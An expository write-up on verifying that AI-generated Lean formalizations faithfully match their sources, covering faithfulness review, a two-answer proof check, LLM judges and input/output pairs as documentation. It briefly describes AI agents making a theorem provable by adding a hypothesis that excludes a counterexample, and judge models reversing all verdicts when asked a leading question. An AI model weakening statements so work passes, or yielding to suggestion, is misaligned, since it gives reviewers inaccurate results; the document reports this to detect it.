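A project that translates a whole textbook will run into many counterexamples and needs a rule for handling them. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* describes one. When AI agents can't prove a statement, they try to prove its negation. If they succeed, the system stops trying to prove the statement and sends it to a *faithfulness review*, which looks for the cause by comparing the Lean statement with the textbook, the original plan for the formalization and the first version that an agent wrote.

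The review is necessary because an agent can easily get rid of a counterexample without finding its cause, by adding a hypothesis that excludes it. The theorem may then be provable, but if the textbook never required the hypothesis, the new theorem covers fewer cases than the original. Adding such a hypothesis is one of the 13 kinds of unfaithful translation on the project's list.

Often the fault was in an earlier definition. The missing side condition described above belongs to a rule for inferring a statement about all objects from a statement about an arbitrary one. The condition requires the object to be arbitrary, and the textbook states it at the end of a long definition. A human expert traced the problem back to the definition. Adding a hypothesis to each later theorem that failed would have hidden the mistake and spread its effects through the project.

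Human experts did much of this work, spending about six person-months on the project and rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and central theorems. They could compare against a published text, which is easier than comparing against an idea in someone's head. Even a published text can contain mistakes, and the edition they used is a corrected version of an earlier one.

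### Two answers to a question that has one

If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful formal version can't be true for two different answers. A tool can therefore detect some bad translations without being given the correct answer.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) turned this into an automatic check. The system leaves a gap in the formal statement where the answer belongs. An AI prover receives several possible answers and tries to prove the statement with one or more of them filled in. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the system flags the statement as unfaithful.

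In one example, each child gets 4 of 12 candies, and the question is how many children there are. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

They tested the method on 626 problems, mostly from school and competition mathematics. Each statement came with the correct answer and seven wrong ones, and two small provers made ten attempts each. For comparison, they applied the method to translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, but with a different number of attempts.

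| Translations | Flagged as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Three open-weight translation models, main experiment | 5.4% of statements |
| The same models, including later experiments | 6.1% of statements (225) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8% of problems (11 of 626) |

These rates are minimums, because the method can flag a statement only if a prover finds two proofs. In the main experiment, the provers found no proof for 54% of the statements. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, they found a proof for 20.3% of the statements, and the method flagged 12.2%. So about 60% of the statements that the provers proved were wrong, presumably because the bad translations were easier to prove.

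The paper prints 15 flagged statements with explanations, and in most of them the hypotheses contradict each other, so that *every* answer would pass. One problem defines a function on the positive integers whose value at 2 has to be −1, but the translation allowed only natural numbers as values. In such cases, the method works as another test for vacuous theorems. It can also find statements that are merely too weak. One problem asks for the quotient when $x^6 - 3$ is divided by $x + 1$, and the translation asked for a q with

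$$x^6 - 3 = (x + 1)\,q + r$$

for some polynomial r. It should also have required the remainder r to be a constant. Without this condition, any q works, because r can make up the difference, and Lean accepted both 1 and 2 as the quotient.

### Asking another model to judge

Lin and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the 225 flagged statements and the original problems, without disclosing that the method had flagged the statements. Both models called 187 of them unfaithful and 17 faithful. Their verdicts differed on 20 of the others, and GPT-6 Astra gave an uncertain verdict on the last one. If all 225 really are unfaithful, Gemini missed 37 (16%) and GPT-6 Astra missed 17 (8%).

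The researchers then returned to the 17 statements that both models had called faithful. For each one, they told the models that the problem has only one answer but Lean had accepted two, and asked the models why they considered the statement faithful. They didn't say which two answers had passed. Both models reversed all 17 verdicts.

These reversals are weak evidence, because the question strongly suggests the desired reply. The researchers asked it only about flagged statements, so we can't tell whether the models would have reversed themselves just as readily on a faithful one. The two proofs in Lean are much better evidence. They are conclusive if the problem has a single answer, and Lin and colleagues had removed the four problems that have several.

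The method can't detect a translation that allows only one answer when that answer is wrong. If the candy problem had been mistranslated as 12 − 4, Lean would have accepted only 8, and the method would not have flagged the error. It also doesn't apply to a theorem without an answer to fill in, or to a program that may return any of several outputs.

### Can a reader judge the pairs without the formula?

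Feng and colleagues suggest that the tests can also serve as documentation. A user can learn what a specification means from the input/output pairs it accepts, without reading any Lean. This would work well for the teacher with the pair [5, 5, 3] → 3, which she would immediately recognise as wrong.

Having a reader check the input-output pairs wouldn't have helped with the three incorrect specifications, at least if the pairs were right. The reader would have confirmed each pair and approved a specification that forbids other correct outputs. A pair also doesn't show what else the specification accepts for the same input, so the reader still depends on the search for wrong outputs.

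Some pairs are also hard to judge. Most people can check the second-highest mark in a list of three, but not the shortest route through thirty cities. A reader who can't work out the answer may trust the one on the screen. Pairs that the model copied from the task description are more trustworthy, since their expected outputs come from the person who wrote the task. If tools marked these pairs, readers could concentrate on the rest.

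None of the experiments in this section asked users to find a model's misreading by looking at input/output pairs. The closest result is from Cunha and colleagues, who found that carefully chosen counterexamples didn't significantly help students correct Alloy specifications. But those students had to repair a formula, and the researchers had already told them whether a correct specification should accept each case. Someone reading input/output pairs has no formula to repair, but must judge for themselves whether a correct specification should accept each pair.

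Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cunha and Macedo on using language models to write test cases for Alloy specifications. The experiments described here also don't measure how often a model that wrote an Alloy specification would repeat its misreading in the tests.

The choice of pairs probably matters more than their number. To check how the specification treats ties, the teacher needs a list with repeated marks, such as [5, 5, 3]. Ten lists without them won't help. One way to find such a pair is to have a model write the specification twice, in separate runs, and search for an input on which the two versions give different answers. The teacher then only has to say whether the answer should be 5 or 3. If both versions contain the same misreading, however, the search finds no difference and the teacher is never asked about it.
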